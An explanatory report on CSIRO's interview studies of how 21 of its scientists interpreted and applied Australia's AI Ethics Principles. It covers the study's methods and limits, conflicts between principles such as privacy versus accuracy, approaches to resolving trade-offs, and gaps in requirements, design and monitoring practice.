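# CSIRO's interview studies of how scientists apply AI ethics principles

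## What did CSIRO study, and how were the interviews done?

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is Australia's national science agency. A growing number of its scientists build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work on health, agriculture, biosecurity, the environment and other areas. Between February and April 2021, three CSIRO researchers interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers about the ethical questions that came up in their AI projects. They framed the interviews around Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that the Australian Government published in 2019. The interviews led to three main papers on "responsible AI", the authors' term for developing and using AI in line with such principles. They also contributed to CSIRO's Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, a collection of reusable practices for people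 who build or govern AI systems.

Several authors, including Conrad Sanderson and the project's leader, Qinghua Lu, worked at Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research unit. CSIRO formed it in 2015 by merging its own digital researchers with National ICT Australia, a research body that was about to lose its federal funding, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026). Data61 had around 1,000 staff and affiliates when its director Jon Whittle, a co-author of all three papers, wrote *What is responsible AI anyway*. In May 2026, CSIRO (2026) said it was combining Data61 with its manufacturing research as CSIRO Technology and would gradually drop the Data61 name.

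### The eight principles and the gap beneath them

The principles came out of a public consultation on a discussion paper that Data61 itself had written, as Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, explain. CSIRO therefore had a hand in the principles before its researchers asked CSIRO scientists how they were applying them. In plain words, and in the order of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), they are:

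- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI should do people, society and the environment some good.
- Human-centred values: AI systems should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to run their own lives.
- Fairness: AI systems should be open to everyone and should not discriminate unfairly against any person, community or group.
- Privacy protection and security: AI systems should respect privacy rights and keep data secure.
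- Reliability and safety: an AI system should do what its makers intended it to do, for as long as it is in use.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them, and what it is doing and why.
- Contestability: people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its output.
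- Accountability: it should be clear who answers for each phase of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee the system.

Each of the eight principles is an aim, and an engineer who accepts them all still has to do most of the work of putting them into practice. Under the contestability principle, for example, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wants people to be able to challenge a system that has a "significant" impact on them, but it leaves the threshold for "significant" to depend on the context and the application. A team building a risk score for hospital patients would have to decide whether the score crosses that threshold, what form a challenge should take, and who should deal with it.

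*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) cited a review that found 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines worldwide, with broad agreement emerging on the main themes. Methods for applying them were much less developed. A second review found that the available tools were difficult to implement, more useful for prompting discussion and recording decisions than for designing a system, and focused more on effects on individuals than on groups or society. Sanderson and colleagues added that the principles seemed to be written with end users and affected people in mind more than the developers who had to follow them. These problems led the researchers to interview developers. They treated the Australian principles as representative of the many similar sets elsewhere. The project aimed to produce concrete advice that developers, managers and regulators could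 reuse, according to CSIRO's *AI you can trust, thanks to new reusable guidelines*.

The role of the principles in Australian policy has changed somewhat since 2021. For industry, the government now offers the six practices in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which the department presents as an evolution of the eight principles. But federal agencies must begin mandatory assessments of their in-scope AI uses by 15 December 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* uses the principles as the standard for those assessments. Binding rules for companies are coming separately. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

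### One set of interviews, three papers

The other two main papers are *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) and *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022). All three papers are based on the same 21 interviews. David Douglas, who conducted some of the interviews and helped to analyse them, describes the papers as products of a single project that ran from 2020 to 2023. When two of the papers agree, their findings usually come from the same interviewees, so the agreement adds no evidence beyond what either paper provides alone.

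The three papers include the same remark under different topics. One interviewee, identified only as participant 16, favoured designing systems to fail safely, but warned that "there's only so much you can think ahead" about how they might fail. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* puts the remark under reliability and safety, Lu and colleagues put it under the assessment of ethical risk, and *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* puts it in the discussion of requirements. Someone who read all three could easily think that three engineers had raised the point.

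The papers differ in how they sort the interview material. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson and colleagues used a "codebook" form of thematic analysis, in which analysts fix the themes first and then assign transcript passages to them. The themes were the eight principles, with narrower subthemes where needed. The researchers analysed what people said and did not look for underlying assumptions. This approach makes it easy to find what developers think about, say, fairness. But because the themes come from the government's list, the analysis cannot show how the scientists would have divided up the subject themselves.

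Lu and colleagues also coded the transcripts by principle, which gave them a count of how often each one came up. Their findings, however, come from open card sorting, a method in which analysts group similar remarks together and let the categories emerge from the groups. They ended up with four categories that follow the life of a software project:

- the overall development process;
- requirements engineering, which means working out what a system has to do and under what constraints;
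- design and implementation;
- deployment and operation.

Lu and colleagues drew 13 numbered findings from this and then proposed a set of patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. They based the patterns on the interviews, a literature review and existing software practice, so a pattern may appear in the paper even if no interviewee asked for it or had tried it.

*Towards Implementing Responsible AI* follows almost the same four stages, but Sanderson and colleagues merged the thematic analysis and the card sorting into one analysis and left out the patterns. An earlier version of the paper circulated in May 2022 as *Towards Operationalising Responsible AI*, the title in Douglas's list of publications, and is not a fourth study. The two later papers on conflicts between principles, from 2023 and 2024, add no interviews. The first compiles tensions from published literature,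 and the second compares ways of resolving them.

### How the interviews ran

The researchers first circulated a call for participation inside CSIRO. The main condition was that volunteers' research or development work, by their own account, involved AI in a substantial way. The researchers then asked interviewees to suggest others, a technique called snowballing. They stopped after interviewing 21 people, when they judged that they had reached "saturation", the point at which further interviews add little new.

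Before the interview, each participant received a short summary of the eight principles. Three interviewers took part in every session, one with a background in machine learning, one in software engineering and one in the ethics of AI. Some sessions were face to face and others were by video. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever the participant said. They first asked participants to pick the three or four principles that mattered most in their own work. For each principle, they asked how it had come up in that work, how the participant had addressed it, and what tools or processes would help. Follow-up questions covered software development, machine learning and AI ethics. At the end, participants could raise ethical problems that the eight principles did not cover.

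Because participants chose where to begin, the published counts of how often each principle came up partly reflect what those 21 people found relevant to their projects. A low count is therefore weak evidence that anyone had neglected a principle. The interviews lasted between 22 and 59 minutes, with a median of 37, or about ten minutes for each chosen principle before allowing for follow-up questions. That is enough time to give an example and an opinion, but hardly enough to reconstruct how a team reached a particular design decision.

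A CSIRO human research ethics committee approved the study, including the interview protocol and the rules for removing identifying details from the transcripts, and every participant gave informed consent. Three researchers analysed the transcripts independently and cross-checked one another's results. This made the analysis less dependent on one person's reading, although the same three researchers had also conducted the interviews.

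### Who took part

Ten of the 21 participants worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Most were senior. Twelve managed other people's work, eight as team leaders and four as group leaders. Another seven were senior or principal scientists or engineers, and the other two were a research scientist and a postgraduate student. Five participants (about 24%) were women.

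This sample represents people who negotiate with clients and choose a project's methods well, but it includes fewer junior staff, who may have a different view of what happens to an ethical requirement when someone has to code it. Lu and colleagues also note that most interviewees worked mainly on research projects and focused more on developing models, the trained components that make predictions, than on the complete systems around them. This matters when judging the papers' claims about what happens after deployment.

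### The limits the authors state

All three papers acknowledge that the interviewees came from a single organisation and may not represent AI developers in general, but point out that they had different roles and levels of expertise, and worked in several research areas and for both internal and external customers. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson and colleagues say only that the study can be relevant to many researchers and development teams, whereas Lu and colleagues, who used the same 21 transcripts, believe their study is "generalisable to most AI system development teams".

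CSIRO's staff are varied, but they all work for a public research agency. One interviewee said that publications were among the organisation's performance measures and that their team raised this with clients during negotiations. Several mentioned approval from a research ethics committee as a normal step when working with sensitive data. A start-up selling software to employers might not measure its performance by publications or need an ethics committee's approval.

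The second limit is self-selection. Participants volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and the researchers accept that this may have narrowed the range of views. They note that the interviewers had no contact with the interviewees beforehand, and that using three interviewers from different backgrounds made it less likely that one person's outlook would shape the questions. These are sensible precautions against interviewer bias, but they do little about bias in who took part. People who answer an email about AI ethics probably care more about the subject than those who delete it, and they may well recommend colleagues who feel the same way. Saturation has a similar limit, since it shows only that the people the researchers were reaching had stopped raising new ideas.

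A third limit appears only in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. Sanderson and colleagues wanted to include Indigenous viewpoints, but they did not ask about the interviewees' ethnic background, and nobody volunteered it. They acknowledge that this may have affected how Indigenous viewpoints were expressed and interpreted, but they propose no remedy. Some interviewees had worked closely with Indigenous communities and described what those communities wanted from a project. The paper's account of Indigenous concerns is therefore at least partly second-hand, and readers cannot tell whether any of it is first-hand.

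The interviews also predate the wide use of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. The last interview took place more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The interviewees talked about analysing genomes, scoring patients' risk of illness, flying drones and forecasting the yield of grasses. In much of this work, the team knew where its training data came from and could retrain the model itself. Developers who build on another company's general-purpose model often can do neither, and the interviews contain no direct evidence about how such developers would apply the eight principles.

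## How did the scientists understand the principles, and what did they do when principles conflicted?

### How often each principle came up

The researchers counted how many of the 21 interviews touched on each principle. Sanderson and colleagues and Lu and colleagues print the same counts:

| Principle | Interviews (of 21) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 | 90% |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 | 86% |
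| Privacy protection and security | 17 | 81% |
| Accountability | 13 | 62% |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 11 | 52% |
| Fairness | 10 | 48% |
| Contestability | 8 | 38% |
| Human-centred values | 3 | 14% |

Participants chose which principles to discuss, and many of their projects did not affect individuals directly, so this table is not a reliable ranking of what the scientists cared about. Participant 8, who worked on decisions about threatened species, found it unclear what fairness would mean for a system that makes no decisions about people. Participant 12, who worked on drones, thought human-centred values applied less where nobody deals with the system directly. The counts add up to 99, or nearly five principles per interview, although participants picked only three or four. Some principles therefore came up without being picked, and the table does not separate these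 from the ones participants chose.

Another reason the bottom row probably understates how much the scientists discussed "human-centred values" is that the analysts attached each remark to the principle it fitted best. A remark about respecting people will often fit a narrower principle better, such as privacy or fairness.

Surveys that do ask practitioners to compare principles rank them differently. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found four such surveys. Privacy came first in all four, but fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two and lower in the other two. Deng and colleagues think differences in context and sampling explain this. If so, interviews with 21 people at one research agency cannot settle the order either.

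### What the scientists took the principles to mean

Most interviewees took the transparency and explainability principle to be about explaining a system's decisions, and said little about telling people that a system is affecting them. When they discussed transparency separately, they often meant the openness of science. Participant 11 linked it to letting other researchers reproduce results, and added that teams often do not release their code because cleaning it up costs money and publishing it usually lowers its commercial value. This is a reasonable way for a scientist to understand transparency, but it does not ensure that patients know when software has scored their risk of illness.

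Participant 11 also thought that explanations matter only for a while: "once I know that it works most of the time", neither explainability nor transparency is necessary. Until then, they help to establish the risk. Participant 2 made a similar point about air travel, since passengers rely on aircraft without understanding them. (Lu and colleagues also print a remark that explainability is "just a temporary requirement until the risk is known", but credit it to participant 14. The other two papers credit the idea to participant 11 alone, so it is hard to tell whether one person or two held it.)

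Sanderson and colleagues accept that explainability may be temporary in some contexts, but add that developers may still need it to check the system and find faults. I think most readers would find an objection from the other end of the system more serious.

A system that works most of the time still fails some people, and they cannot easily challenge a result without knowing how the system produced it.

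Fairness had at least three meanings. For participant 3, it meant training on diverse data. One remedy for unbalanced data is to discard samples from over-represented groups, which the participant called "a very crude approach" because the discarded samples may contain important variation. Weighting the samples avoids that loss, but someone has to choose the weights. Participant 7 described fairness both as non-discrimination, achieved by removing identifying information, and as ensuring that those who bear a system's burdens get its benefits. These meanings can conflict in practice, because a team that has deleted every record of ethnicity cannot easily check whether its system works equally well for each ethnic group. Sanderson and colleagues advise the project team, clients and stakeholders to agree on a definition at the start.

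Contestability often meant that the user could overrule the system. In participant 18's clinical example, clinicians could send a patient for review even if the system had not flagged the patient as high risk. This safeguard is useful, but it lets clinicians challenge the system, whereas the government's principle is about the people the system affects. Participant 20 doubted that clients would be able to evaluate or contest an output even if they were given an explanation.

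The interviewees disagreed most openly about accountability. Participant 12 held that "the creator of technology is as responsible" as the people who decide how to use it. Participant 11 said that a system's performance in ten years' time is "not under our control" and that developers shouldn't really care about it. Participant 13 thought this kind of accountability did not apply to projects still in research and development. Participant 8's experience gives the complaint about control some support, because a client agreed on the criteria for a system, then ignored its recommendations and decided on other criteria. But lack of control over a client is a weaker excuse for faults that the developer could have foreseen. Under the principle, someone should answer for each phase of a system's life, but it is left open how far a developer's share extends into later phases.

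Some concerns did not fit any of the eight principles. Participants 11 and 12 raised facial recognition and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Participant 11 said that everybody has "a comfort line" about such work, and that this has nothing to do with privacy or fairness. The principles describe how to build a system well, and several interviewees noted that they give no guidance on where AI should not be used. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that organisations write their own policy on permissible uses.

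### The Indigenous co-design project

Participant 14 described a project, created jointly by researchers and Indigenous partners, that tested several of the principles at once. The participant questioned the assumption that "openness and transparency is going to be our only pathway" to an ethical outcome. A community that wants to keep ownership of its data may have good reason not to open it to everyone. Who should see the data depends on whose country it comes from, whose knowledge it contains and whether it concerns a sacred place. The project could still make its methods of analysis and presentation open while keeping the data closed.

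Participant 14 said the team also made the system "really biased to an Indigenous group". The bias was explicit and intended to make sense to the people the project served, although it sounds like a breach of the fairness principle. A system that gives priority to a community's own knowledge, for that community's use, differs from one that quietly applies one group's assumptions to everyone. The partners also had their own view of accountability, saying they had to benefit "from the process, not just the outcome", which included gaining skills with digital technology.

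Sanderson and colleagues conclude that Indigenous people should co-design such projects, and point to the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The case rests on one interviewee's account, so it shows that the standard reading of fairness can fail but not how often it does.

### Splitting the principles for developers

Sanderson and colleagues responded to these interpretations by proposing "design notes" to accompany the principles and give developers specific suggestions and reusable design methods. A note on fairness, for example, might include a suggestion that teams record how they filled in missing values, which data fields they left out and what they did to reduce bias.

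The notes would also split three of the combined principles. They would separate privacy from security because security mostly calls for ordinary good software engineering, while privacy in AI needs its own methods, such as removing identifying details. They would separate transparency from explainability so that developers don't satisfy one and forget the other. Reliability and safety might also be better as separate principles. Sanderson and colleagues advise against merging transparency with contestability, because developers have to address them separately.

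This would make each principle easier to act on, but it would not help a developer who can satisfy one principle only by compromising another. A longer list also contains more pairs that might conflict. Eight principles make 28 pairs, and eleven make 55.

### Where the principles conflicted

The most familiar conflict was between privacy and accuracy, which Participant 5 called "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Models generally become more accurate with more and richer data, but teams protect privacy by collecting less, removing identifying details or combining individual records into totals. Participant 1 noted that methods that protect privacy without combining records could better preserve the data's statistical properties.

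One such method is differential privacy, which limits how much any single person's data can change the result. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *R*,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in R]+\delta$$

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that developers typically achieve this by capping the influence of each training example and then adding random noise. The cap can also harm fairness. A model tends to make larger errors on an under-represented group, and those errors would normally lead to large corrections that improve its performance on that group, but the cap weakens these corrections.

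Scientists discussed the trade-off between explainability and accuracy in several interviews. Participant 17 said a team might choose "a suboptimal method that is transparent and explainable" over a better-performing black box. Participant 18 said their team had made this choice, accepting slightly lower performance because the other model's predictions would have been harder to explain.

Researchers disagree about how often it is necessary to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off "contentious". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac and found that interpretable ones could be very accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so one of them may be simple. Participant 18's account is good evidence that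 a team faced a choice between two particular models, but weaker evidence that no model could have been both accurate and interpretable.

Reliability and fairness conflicted in medical research. Participant 11 explained that researchers may restrict their data, for instance to one ethnic group, because less variation makes a signal easier to find. They check only later whether the signal holds for other groups. If that check never happens, the excluded groups get either an unreliable tool or none. Participant 11 did care about fairness, and wanted a loan system to treat every population alike.

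Lu and colleagues' Finding 9 is that when principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and let it override the other, instead of working out a balance and leaving the final decision on values and risks to stakeholders. They also heard little about methods for handling trade-offs. They don't count the cases, and most of the quotations show that a conflict existed but don't show who resolved it. In at least one partial exception, participant 13's team negotiated openness and confidentiality with its clients, though a client is only one stakeholder and often not the person the system affects.

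A more recent study suggests that developers may not see such decisions as conflicts between principles. Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, presented three hypothetical dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Most participants rarely reasoned from the ethical values on the researchers' list. Some appealed to the law and the customer's wishes, others to technical safeguards, and others to moral responsibility. The sample is small, but if people approach the same dilemma so differently, the decision depends a good deal on who makes it.

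### Ten interactions between principles

The two follow-up papers address this gap using published literature and argument. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) compiles ten interactions among six qualities of AI systems: accuracy, robustness (working as expected under varied conditions, including deliberate attacks), fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency.

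| Qualities | What the 2023 paper reports |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Depends: training against attacks may help with small datasets but tends to reduce accuracy with large ones |
| Accuracy and fairness | Conflict: fairness measures typically reduce overall accuracy |
| Accuracy and privacy | Usually conflict: the loss is often minor, but larger for under-represented groups |
| Accuracy and explainability | Often conflict, though developers can adjust a model's complexity to find a balance |
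| Fairness and robustness | Depends on the method and the task |
| Fairness and privacy | Usually conflict, though special methods can reduce the harm |
| Fairness and transparency | Usually help each other, unless people use the disclosed details to game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Can help each other: one method can serve both |
| Transparency and explainability | Help each other |
| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Often conflict: published details can help attackers, though secrecy is a doubtful defence |

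The list shows that a gain on one principle does not always mean a loss on another. Sanderson and colleagues chose qualities for which they could find literature, and left out accountability partly because it is hard to quantify. Contestability and wellbeing are also missing, so the list covers the conflicts that researchers can measure most easily.

The entry on privacy and robustness looks too optimistic as a general rule. Cresswell, who looked for harmful interactions, cites a test of six common defences against attacks on a model's inputs. All six made it easier to tell whether a particular person's data had been in the training set. Both accounts can be right, because a method designed for both privacy and robustness may achieve both, while a standard defence that a team adds for one can damage the other.

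Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that such conflicts arise because each goal requires a model to stay stable under a different kind of change. Fairness requires stability when a protected characteristic such as gender changes, privacy when one person's data enters or leaves the training set, and robustness when the surroundings change. But a model can become more accurate on the existing data by using any pattern that predicts well, including those that the other goals rule out. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a model of cause and effect can reduce the conflict by blocking only the unacceptable causal routes to a prediction. A medical system could then use a real difference in disease risk between men and women without using gender as a proxy for something irrelevant, though someone would still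 have to decide which routes are acceptable.

### Five ways to decide

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of deciding between conflicting principles. The simplest is to follow the dominant principle, much as Finding 9 described. This is quick, but it leaves no room for balance and can amount to lip service to ethics. Another approach starts from a risk, such as an impostor getting into a bank account. The team accepts some loss of privacy to reduce that risk, then adds safeguards to limit the damage. This ties the decision to a real problem, but the team may misjudge the risk, and the safeguards may not be enough.

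A third approach comes from requirements engineering. The team draws a diagram that links each possible model and type of data to the qualities it would improve or worsen. The paper's example is a bank that wants to recognise customers when they log in. The bank can use either a hidden Markov model (a type of statistical model) or a deep neural network, and either speech alone or speech with images of the customer's face. In the example, the neural network adds 5% to accuracy but is harder to explain, and the face images add 10% but reduce privacy.

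The diagram shows that the bank has two separate decisions to make. Face data brings twice the gain, but every customer who enrols gives up some privacy. The loss of explainability matters most to customers whom the system wrongly turns away and to the staff who have to help them. If a 5% gain is enough, the bank does not need the face data. However, the diagrams become hard to read as the team adds more models, data types and principles.

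The fourth approach turns the choice into a score. The team rates each option on several qualities, gives each quality a weight, and adds up the results:

$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here *s* is an option's score on a quality and *w* is the weight of that quality. Take some invented numbers. A simpler model scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for explainability, and a neural network scores 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, the simpler model wins:

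- simpler model: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75
- neural network: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

With a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on explainability, the neural network wins:

- simpler model: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63
- neural network: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

The result changes when the weight on accuracy passes about 0.71. The team cannot calculate whether the weight should be above or below that, so choosing it is still a value judgement. Recording that judgement in a formula is useful because other people can see the weights and object to them. They can also dispute the scores, since explainability has no natural unit.

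The fifth approach, principlism, comes from medical ethics. It allows one principle to override another only if the decision meets six conditions:

1. There is a stronger justification for the principle that wins.
2. Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as possible.
5. The team minimises the harmful effects.
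6. The team treats those affected impartially.

If the neural network alone made the bank's login accurate enough, the third of these conditions would probably rule out using face data. The sixth also poses a problem, because face recognition has been less accurate for women with darker skin, as Sanderson and colleagues noted in 2023. Two careful teams could apply all six conditions and still disagree, for instance because one wants the greatest total benefit and the other puts the worst-off first. AI developers also lack the shared goals and long professional history that support this approach in medicine.

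Sanderson and colleagues do not think any of the five approaches will suit every organisation, so they combine them in a three-step framework. The team looks for likely conflicts at the start of the design, uses one or more of the approaches to set priorities or weights, then justifies and documents its decision. The researchers report no trial of the framework on a real project. It would make a one-sided choice easier to spot and question, but no step requires the team to consult the people affected, such as the bank's customers. The lack of stakeholder involvement was half of the problem in Finding 9.

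## Where did development practice fall short of the principles?

Only one of the 13 numbered findings that Lu and colleagues drew from the interviews concerns conflicts between principles. The other 12 follow an AI system from planning to operation, and only some describe a shortfall. Findings 1, 5, 6, 10 and 12 concern things that teams were not doing, or lacked the tools or guidance to do. Findings 3, 4, 8 and 13 are mostly recommendations, such as attaching ethics certificates to AI components. Findings 2 and 7 clarify what people mean by "trust" and "responsible", and Finding 11 describes something the scientists did well. Lu and colleagues support most findings with one to three quotations and don't count how many interviewees raised each point.

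### Planning and requirements

Lu and colleagues conclude that teams did assess ethical risks, but usually only once, at a particular step, and then forgot about the assessment. Their main evidence is participant 10, whose team "went through a lengthy process to understand the privacy concerns" and then built in privacy controls. That sounds fairly thorough, and the quotation doesn't show whether the team returned to the assessment later. The "forgetting" is therefore the researchers' inference, perhaps from parts of the interviews that they did not print. Their worry is reasonable, since a system that keeps learning from new data may behave differently a year after its assessment. Participant 12 asked when an assessment of such a system is ever complete.

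In *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson and colleagues also report that teams typically checked each risk in isolation, mostly in the data and the model, using frameworks not designed for AI. Even an excellent privacy assessment can miss a model that works badly for one group of patients. Sanderson and colleagues note in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* that ethics committees typically review only research that directly involves people, so a project can raise privacy concerns without ever coming before a committee.

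Participant 9, who worked on forecasting the yield of a grass species, provides the example for requirements. The participant said a project leader might present the aim as better forecasts, and "you do feel good" about the environmental benefit. But nobody could test a system against that feeling. To give two invented examples, testable requirements might state how accurate the forecasts must be in a dry year and what farmers should be able to do better as a result. The first concerns the system's output and the second its outcome, and Lu and colleagues want teams to specify both.

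They generalize too far from this one remark when they conclude in Finding 6 that responsible AI requirements in general are "either omitted or mostly stated as high-level objectives". Participant 1 treated the removal of identifying details as a firm requirement, and it determined how the team combined its data. Participant 7's client cared about the environment partly because its own customers imposed environmental requirements, so even wellbeing could enter a project as a compliance requirement. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* more carefully reports that only some principles, including wellbeing, were often expressed as indirect objectives. Privacy and security were the most discussed requirements, but even privacy could come up late. Participant 10's team had to consult a privacy officer and then warn a client about a potential problem with personal information.

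### Design

Lu and colleagues conclude in Finding 10 that the projects had under-explored considering ethics in the design of the whole system. They argue that teams should do this because parts other than the model can fail while the model works as intended. For example, a patient's risk score also depends on a database, a screen and a clinician's judgement.

The only quotation under that finding comes from participant 13, who hoped to reuse a complete development pipeline with data from a different environment. Lu and colleagues infer that teams did not understand the ethical consequences of such reuse well, but participant 13 didn't say so. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* includes a remark under privacy that supports the finding better. Participant 3 described a design that protected privacy by splitting genomic data across several machines, so that each handled only part of a genome.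 The participant said the data was split "not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient".

Other interviewees did think about the whole system. Participant 12 pointed out that a drone's remote pilot may try to switch off the autonomous mode and find that nothing happens because the radio link has failed. Finding 8 includes the suggestion that designers should be able to make an AI component easy to switch off. For the drone, adding a switch is not enough, because someone also has to decide what the aircraft should do when it loses contact.

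Lu and colleagues report that checks were often manual, but they give only one example. Participant 13's team had to go through a lot of footage to make sure no frame had a person in it. Lu and colleagues suggest that software for detecting people could do this. It would save a lot of time, but it can miss people, so the team would still have to decide how many misses to accept and check a sample by hand.

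The scientists did better at presenting results to users (Finding 11). Participant 14 designed reports that showed the same data in different ways and asked people which made sense to them. When participant 18's team first met its stakeholders, the stakeholders wanted to see the interface and a couple of patients' risk profiles, and none of them asked about the algorithm's predictive performance.

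### Operation

Participant 18 warned that a model built on ten-year-old clinical data would not represent the current risks of a disease. The participant considered recalibration on new data the minimum and thought some systems might need to be rebuilt completely. Participant 7 wanted monitoring to warn clients who were still within a limit but slowly approaching it. Both participants were giving opinions about what teams should do, and neither quotation describes what happened to a particular system after its release.

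Lu and colleagues combine this demand for monitoring with a criticism of machine learning operations (MLOps), the practices and tools that teams use to deploy and maintain models. They say MLOps offered limited guidance on ethical requirements. That may well have been true in 2021, but none of the quotations they print under this finding mentions MLOps, so the criticism is theirs rather than their interviewees'.

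The studies' evidence on record-keeping is more direct. Most interviewees used tools such as GitHub or Bitbucket to keep successive versions of their code. But the same code can produce a different model when a team changes the training data or settings, so an investigator who has only the code may be unable to reproduce a disputed result. Finding 13 is a recommendation to track versions of the data, model, code and settings together. At least one interviewee, Participant 4, had experience of something close to this, and described very strict rules that required a label on every piece of code and every output so that anyone could audit the work.

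### Remedies for organisations

In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson and colleagues propose a reproducibility checklist, a record of what someone would need to know to reproduce a system's output. It has eight items:

- how the team pre-processed the data;
- how it scaled or normalised the data;
- what it did to reduce bias;
- how it set the model's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training;
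- which algorithms it chose;
- which variables it used to make predictions;
- how it turned categories into numbers;
- how it handled correlations between variables.

One project team had already recorded five of the checklist's items for a simple clustering model, which sorts similar cases into groups. The checklist therefore looks practical, at least for a small model. However, it has no item for the version of the data or code, so it would not solve the tracking problem by itself.

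Sanderson and colleagues recommend two other documents that would help with this. A datasheet describes how a dataset's creators collected, cleaned and labelled it, and the uses they recommend for it. A model card gives a model's version, intended use and error rates, and the names and versions of the datasets used to develop it.

Sanderson and colleagues also suggest starting each project with a data planner. Project leaders already had to explain why they wanted data, who would have access to it and what would happen to it at the end. The planner would also cover whether the project needs AI and how the team will address each relevant principle. For the whole organisation, they recommend seminars or online training and a review of existing software, including software from outside suppliers, in addition to their proposed policy on permitted uses of AI. In controversial areas such as defence,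 the organisation might also need to look into its business partners.

Most of these remedies produce documents, which a team can fill in once and forget as easily as a risk assessment. Someone would have to be responsible for updating the documents. Sanderson and colleagues don't report testing any of the remedies on a project.

### Which gaps recur elsewhere

Vague requirements also appear outside CSIRO. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners, whose combined experience covered 23 countries, for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Teams documented fairness requirements inconsistently, stakeholders interpreted them differently, and teams often put model performance, missing features and deadlines ahead of fairness. This study is better evidence for the requirements gap than the grass forecast, although it covers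 only fairness.

The review of 161 industry studies by Deng and colleagues had similar findings. More than 100 of the studies found that guidance, policies and tools were too abstract for development work. More than 120 found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, including people whose job was responsible AI. The CSIRO interviews are one of the 161 studies, so the review is not completely independent of them, but one study makes little difference to totals this large.

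Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and discussed the results with four industry experts. Two-thirds of the survey respondents rated collaboration between disciplines as important or extremely critical for responsible AI. Yet about 30% never worked with experts from fields such as ethics or law on AI projects, and only about 4% always did. Most respondents gave their organisation's methods for responsible AI a middling score, and more called its ethics training "not effective" than "very effective", though most answers fell in between. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums, and about half of the respondents worked in software development but not mainly on AI, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

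Teams elsewhere may check for risk less thoroughly than CSIRO's did. In *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos (2024) studied 25 practitioners on four AI projects at a large South American software company. One participant said the team had never had a separate stage for identifying bias and relied on general assessments of how the model behaved. Like CSIRO's scientists, participants also described problems with data that changed over time and the high cost of good data.

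The gap in operation has changed since 2021, and a lack of tools no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found many designs for monitoring models and tracing their history. One system, LIFEDATA, tracks versions of datasets, labels and model checkpoints together, which is much of what Finding 13 calls for. But few of the studies tested their designs over long periods in real use, and adoption is patchy. The review cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories in which developers used simple experiment-tracking tools far more than tools for checking models after deployment. In another analysis, of 85 projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers rarely logged fairness measures or privacy settings. Open-source projects may differ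 from company systems, however.

Monitoring is also harder than the CSIRO interviews suggest. Poorly calibrated monitors can raise so many alarms that staff ignore them or turn them off. With clinical systems like participant 18's, if a high-risk score leads a doctor to treat a patient who then stays well, it is also difficult to know whether the treatment worked or the score was wrong. Two of the experts who spoke to Murali Rani and colleagues said that continuous monitoring depends on an organisation's resources or on the type of project.

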